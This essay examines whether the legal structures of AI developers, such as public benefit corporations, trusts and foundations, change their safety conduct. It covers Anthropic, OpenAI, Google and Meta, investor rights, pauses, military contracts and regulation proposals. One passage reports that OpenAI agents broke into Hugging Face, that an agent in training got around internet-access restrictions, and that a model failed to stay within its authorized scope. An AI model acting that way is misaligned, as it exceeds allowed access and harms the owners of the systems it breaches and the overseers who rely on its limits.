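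Founders can get a protection most easily before they have raised much money. Anthropic wrote its future trust into the documents for its first large funding round in 2021, so investors who disliked it could decline to invest. A popular company can also set terms when it goes public. *The IPO wave will enshrine the AI gods' control over the future* (Whitehead, May 2026) describes a new Nasdaq rule that lets very large companies join the Nasdaq-100 index after 15 trading days instead of three months. Funds that track the index then have to buy the stock almost immediately, which leaves other investors with less power to demand changes. Public pension funds have been lobbying for time limits on founders' extra votes, but a fund that must buy the shares has little bargaining power.

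Founders have the most power in a sale while they can still choose another buyer or accept less money. They should use that time to ask for rights that don't depend on the new owner's cooperation. The seats of Ben & Jerry's directors turned out to depend on it. A separate class of stock, like the one Anthropic's trust holds, is harder to get around, but it offers little protection if the staff, computers and code move into the buyer's own divisions, as DeepMind's did.

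A company is likely to remove such limits when it urgently needs money or when the limits start to cost investors money. Both were true of OpenAI in 2024. OpenAI removed its profit caps, but its nonprofit kept control, largely because the attorneys general of California and Delaware could go to court and did not need the investors' money.

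## Does legal form change what AI developers do?

OpenAI's nonprofit still chooses the company's directors, but this helps the public only if it changes what OpenAI trains and releases. People who argue about legal form often conflate three claims that each need separate evidence: that a structure allows directors to put safety first, that it requires them to, and that it causes them to.

The easiest effect of legal form to prove is the permission it gives directors, because statutes, charters and court rulings set it out. Delaware lets the directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) give up some profit for public benefit, and the MPower ruling held that they have no duty to get the best price in a sale. But directors of an ordinary corporation can also delay a model if they argue that an accident would hurt the business. The extra permission a PBC gives therefore matters mainly when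 caution will permanently cost stockholders money.

A legal obligation must be clear enough for a breach to be identified, and someone must have the right to enforce it. The best evidence that legal form changes what developers do would be a case in which a court or an attorney general made a developer act more safely than its directors wanted. The PBC statute is unlikely to produce such a case because it only requires directors to balance the public's interests against stockholders' returns. OpenAI's rule is stricter because its directors must ignore those returns on safety and security questions, but no court appears to have applied it.

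The wording of the mission could affect such a case. OpenAI's tax filing for 2024, released in November 2025, omits "safely" from its mission statement, along with an earlier phrase about being unconstrained by a need to make money. Business Standard's *OpenAI drops 'safely' from mission as new structure tests AI's loyalties*, by a scholar of nonprofit accountability, argues that it will be hard to hold either of OpenAI's boards accountable for safety. Jesse Fried told Gioino that the change was "not that consequential", because the attorneys general still require the foundation to focus on safety. He is probably right about the foundation's duties today, but "safely" would have helped an attorney general in a dispute over what those duties cover.

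The hardest question to answer is whether a structure leads directors to act differently. The most convincing evidence would be a record of a foundation or trust stopping something managers wanted to do, but such records are rare. Zico Kolter's testimony that OpenAI's safety committee had twice formally asked for a delay comes close, though outsiders can't tell whether managers would have waited anyway. Ellen Aprill, the tax law professor, told Stokel-Walker that "it's really hard to know how well a company is governed" because companies don't have to publish much.

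It is hard to isolate the effect of legal form by comparing what different developers did in similar situations, because founders who worry about safety are more likely to choose an unusual form. If Anthropic turned out to be more careful than Meta, the reason might be its founders and not its Long-Term Benefit Trust.

### The AI Now study

In November 2026 the AI Now Institute, a research organization, published a comparison by the law professor Maroussia Lévesque of the legal structures and conduct of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Because OpenAI has changed its legal form twice, she can also compare it with its own past. She finds that all three companies "ultimately move to the beat of the market" and resolve conflicts in favor of financial interest.

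Her main explanation is the cost of building AI, which forces developers to keep raising money. Anthropic grew very fast but still made an operating loss of $1.26 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026. The need to raise money explains OpenAI and Anthropic better than Google, which can fund AI research with profits from its other businesses. If Google gives way too, dependence on new investors can't be the whole reason.

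*Coming Soon* (Lévesque, 2026), a short announcement of the study, concludes that corporate structure alone doesn't force companies to live up to their missions. Three companies are enough to support that, since it would take only one that abandoned its mission despite its structure. The announcement also puts the conclusion more strongly, saying that these structures "cannot withstand financial pressure", which three companies can't establish.

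Google, OpenAI and Anthropic compete with one another, including for chips and researchers, so each is likely to give way to financial pressure sometimes. Anthropic's trust might still make it give way later than Google would, or on fewer questions. Measuring that difference would require comparing many more companies, ideally alike in everything except legal form, but only a handful build models as advanced as theirs.

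Lévesque expects companies to have even less incentive to put their missions first once they are listed. But she also thinks a listing gives outsiders new ways to hold them to their commitments, through shareholder activism and securities law. At Anthropic, activists can't outvote the founders, so a stockholder resolution could embarrass managers but not defeat them.

Securities law may be more useful, because it makes a listed company liable for misleading investors about something important. Suppose Petrel, the invented start-up, were listed and told investors that it never released a model that had failed a safety test. If it had released one, and the share price fell when the news came out, stockholders could sue. They would be suing over the false statement, not the release, so Petrel could protect itself by promising investors less.

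### Guardians who do too much

In the paper that Fortune covered in June 2026, Fried and Idan Reiter argue that outside "guardians", such as OpenAI's foundation directors and Anthropic's trustees, may do too much. They also accept the usual criticism that guardians will give in to founders, investors and employees with equity.

In their view, the OpenAI board that dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 failed in the same way as the directors of Ben & Jerry's. The board nearly wiped out the investors and brought about the opposite of what it wanted. Altman got his job back and most of the directors left. Researchers with a reputation for caring about safety, including Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati, eventually left too and started competing companies.

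This argument is weaker for OpenAI than for the ice-cream company. It is unclear how far concern for safety motivated the directors, since a review for the new board attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust. Nobody knows how carefully OpenAI would have developed its models if the directors had done nothing. The researchers who left can also work on safety elsewhere, although Gioino notes that neither Sutskever nor Murati gave their new companies guardians.

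Fried and Reiter write in a footnote that they don't know whether OpenAI's guardians are socially desirable, and that one can hope the guardians will do neither too little nor too much. They don't claim that the public would be better off without guardians, and their paper is more convincing about the risk to investors than about any harm to everyone else.

Fried and Reiter consider Anthropic's design better for investors because a large enough majority of stockholders can dismiss the trust. They call this a "kill switch" and expect trustees to back down before anyone uses it. They concede that it also makes trustees more likely to do too little. But they wrote in May 2026, and under the prospectus Anthropic published in October, much of this power appears to have moved from outside investors to founders and employees. If so, investors are less protected than Fried and Reiter supposed, and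 the trustees have more reason to fear the people they oversee.

Fried and Reiter also doubt that guardians at one or two companies can do much good, because competitors without guardians will quickly take whatever profitable business the careful companies turn down.

### Military contracts, pauses and delays

In 2024, Anthropic agreed to let the US Defense Department use its Claude models for classified work, under a contract that restricted mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In Mounk's *Dean Ball on Who Should Control AI*, Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, says the department decided in the fall of 2025 that the contract's restrictions were too onerous. Anthropic relaxed some of its limits but largely kept those on surveillance and weapons. The department then dropped Anthropic as a contractor and labeled Claude a supply-chain risk, which threatened Anthropic's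 sales to other military contractors. In the spring of 2026, Google signed a deal with the department that surprised and angered some Google employees, according to Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*.

Anthropic's refusal is hard to reconcile with Lévesque's finding that financial interest always wins. The refusal may have earned the company some goodwill among customers and researchers, but it had an obvious immediate cost. PBC status would have helped Anthropic's directors defend that cost to stockholders. But a company can turn down military work without a trust. Google, an ordinary corporation, decided in 2018 not to renew its own Pentagon contract, Project Maven, after employees protested.

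Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company tests and protects its models, used to include a pledge to pause development if its safeguards weren't good enough. Anthropic removed the pledge in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Pausing sets a developer back most in a close race, which is also when the pressure to cut testing short is greatest.

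Neither Anthropic's trust nor its public-benefit duty kept the company to one of its best-known safety commitments. The previous policy required the board to consult the trust about changes, so the trustees presumably knew about this one. They might reasonably have agreed with it, since if a careful developer stops alone, a careless one may take the lead. Their appointees were also not yet known to be a majority of the board.

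In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Zvi Mowshowitz describes an exchange in which a critic, Nathan Calvin, listed the lost pledge among Anthropic's failings. Dario Amodei countered with a list of costly decisions, including the dispute with the Defense Department, a refusal to sell to companies based in China, and the delay of a model called Mythos. Mowshowitz agrees that these decisions cost Anthropic a good deal, but thinks other considerations forced several of them.

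Mythos could find unknown security flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic judged it too dangerous for public release and gave it to chosen partners, such as Apple and JPMorgan Chase, so they could fix the flaws. Persuasion's *AI Companies Aren’t Evil. But They Are Reckless* (2026) objects that Anthropic decided this alone, and notes that unauthorized users got access to the model anyway. The White House later asked Anthropic not to give Mythos to more customers, though Transformer points out that it had no specific legal authority to stop the company.

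OpenAI slowed down after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. In August it announced a two-week pause in some of the training that prepares its latest models for release, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In September an agent in training got around restrictions on its internet access, and OpenAI paused all other training of its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). It then shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorized scope, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

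Ordinary corporations held back models too. Mark Zuckerberg said that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, 2026). Business Today reported that Google restricted access to its Gemini 4 Argon model at first (*Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks*, 2026). Google's restriction is weaker evidence of caution, because a company may also restrict access when it is short of computing capacity.

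| Developer and legal form | Decision | Known part of a foundation, trust or benefit duty |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, PBC with trust | Kept two limits on military use | None |
| Anthropic | Dropped its pledge to pause | Board had to consult the trust; the trust's advice is unknown |
| Anthropic | Withheld Mythos from the public | None |
| OpenAI, PBC with foundation | Paused training | None |
| OpenAI | Shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | None, though the foundation's safety committee could have halted the release |
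| Google, ordinary corporation | Signed a military deal; restricted Argon | Not applicable |
| Meta, ordinary corporation | Delayed Muse | Not applicable |

"None" means only that there is no public sign of one. Kolter could have called Altman about GPT-6.1 Astra without anyone outside OpenAI knowing.

Developers of each legal form in the table have sometimes chosen caution. OpenAI's pauses were the most drastic, but they came just after it had a very serious accident. Counting pauses would therefore make the company that most needed to pause look more cautious than it was.

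AI developers with different legal forms have weakened their safety commitments. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all been "moving the goalposts". No company it graded got higher than a C+, according to WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026). These grades can't settle whether structure changes what developers do, because the Future of Life Institute (2026) includes company structure among its indicators. A higher grade for Anthropic might partly reflect the fact that it has a trust.

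### Structures, people or law

Supporters of binding structures argue that a company's present leaders won't always be in charge. Fried, though a critic of the existing guardians, agrees that whoever designs a company should "imagine successors who are not as congenial". Yoshino and Lemos (2026), in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, draw on their experience as members of the independent board that Meta launched in 2019 to oversee its social networks. They think an AI company's overseers should be able to make binding decisions, choose their own members and have funding that the company can't withdraw. They also want overseers to publish their decisions and apply standards that the company can't change for its own convenience. Fan and Nguyen, two law professors who examined OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, would amend corporate law to require AI start-ups to have a safety committee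 on the board.

But overseers are eventually replaced too. If they choose their own successors and the company can't cut their funding, a board of careful experts could gradually become timid or careless, and nobody could remove it. Publishing the board's decisions would help outsiders notice the decline but wouldn't give them a way to reverse it.

Demis Hassabis spent years trying to get a legal guarantee from Google and came to believe that trust and influence inside the company work better. His career offers some support for this. DeepMind's safety board is known to have met only once, while Hassabis ran Google's main AI laboratory for more than three years and is now Alphabet's chief scientist. Someone in his position can hear about a project early enough to change it and influence decisions that nobody foresaw when drafting a contract.

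Nobody else can rely on Demis Hassabis's influence at Google. He can't pass it on to a successor, and outsiders can't tell which of them has influenced the other. He obtained the ban on military uses of DeepMind's technology in 2014, but in 2025 he helped announce that Google was dropping its list of prohibited applications.

Employees with less standing can lose their influence suddenly. Late in 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, in simultaneous meetings. Wiblin reports in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* that, by their account, OpenAI gave each of them a different reason. OpenAI later mentioned a larger breach of trust without giving exact details, and The Wall Street Journal traced the dismissals to an investigation of leaks. OpenAI may have had good grounds, but its other researchers could easily conclude that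 objecting is risky. Wiblin still thinks pressure from staff and the public has achieved a lot for the modest effort involved, because companies fear losing the researchers they need.

Other critics believe that only public law can bind developers. De Brún and Satija call benefit-corporation status a "mirage of altruism" that helps companies avoid regulation. Basis Point Insight's *AI's Corporate Shell Game Must End* calls it "ethics-washing" and gives xAI's polluting data center in Memphis as an example. This is a poor example, because xAI gave up the status before it began building there.

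The best argument for public law is that it can apply to every developer at once. Persuasion attributes the industry's recklessness to a belief that all the leading companies share: "If I don't build it, someone else will." A law that made all of them wait for the same safety tests would weaken that excuse, at least within one country. It would also stop competitors from taking the business that a careful company refuses. Leo Strine, the former Delaware chief justice who defended PBC directors' freedom in 2014, makes outside regulation central to his later work on AI and warns against letting corporations undermine it (Strine, 2025).

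Lawmakers could also rely on liability, the approach in *AI Accountability from the Outside In* (Petrin, 2026). If Petrel has to pay for the damage its model does, even directors who care only about profit have a reason to test the model properly. But Petrel can't pay more than it owns, so liability does less to prevent a disaster where the damages would be many times that amount.

Developers also strongly influence what the law will require. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compares the positions of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI and finds many proposals but few clear rules. In June 2026 Google suggested a new regulator for the most advanced models. The industry would fund the regulator and help govern it under a federal agency's supervision. *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* (Gondwe, 2026)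 points out that Google wants this regulator to weigh safety against "speed to market in a global race". A regulator with that instruction could find it hard to delay a model while the evidence was incomplete.

The accord that six technology companies signed at the White House in September leaves audits to the companies' own boards and gives no public authority the power to receive reports or impose penalties, as Görgen (2026) notes in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*. Such an accord adds very little to the private structures that advocates of public law consider too weak.

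Anthropic's draft of a federal AI law, which leaked in the fall, would have created a power to halt training but made it very hard to use. According to Wiblin, only the US commerce secretary could request an order to halt training, and only from one federal court in Washington. The government would have to prove an imminent risk and show that nothing less restrictive would work. The order would lapse after 45 days. The draft would also have stopped states from requiring developers to publish safety plans or report incidents.

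Wiblin thinks the proposal is wrong but understands why Anthropic doesn't want to give federal officials more discretion. The Defense Department had just punished the company for refusing to lift limits on surveillance and weapons, and an official with broad power to halt training could use that power as a similar punishment. He suggests also letting state attorneys general apply to the court, so that safety wouldn't depend on one federal official. Anthropic has promised to rewrite the part of the proposal that overrides state law, but when Wiblin wrote, it had not offered to let states halt training themselves.
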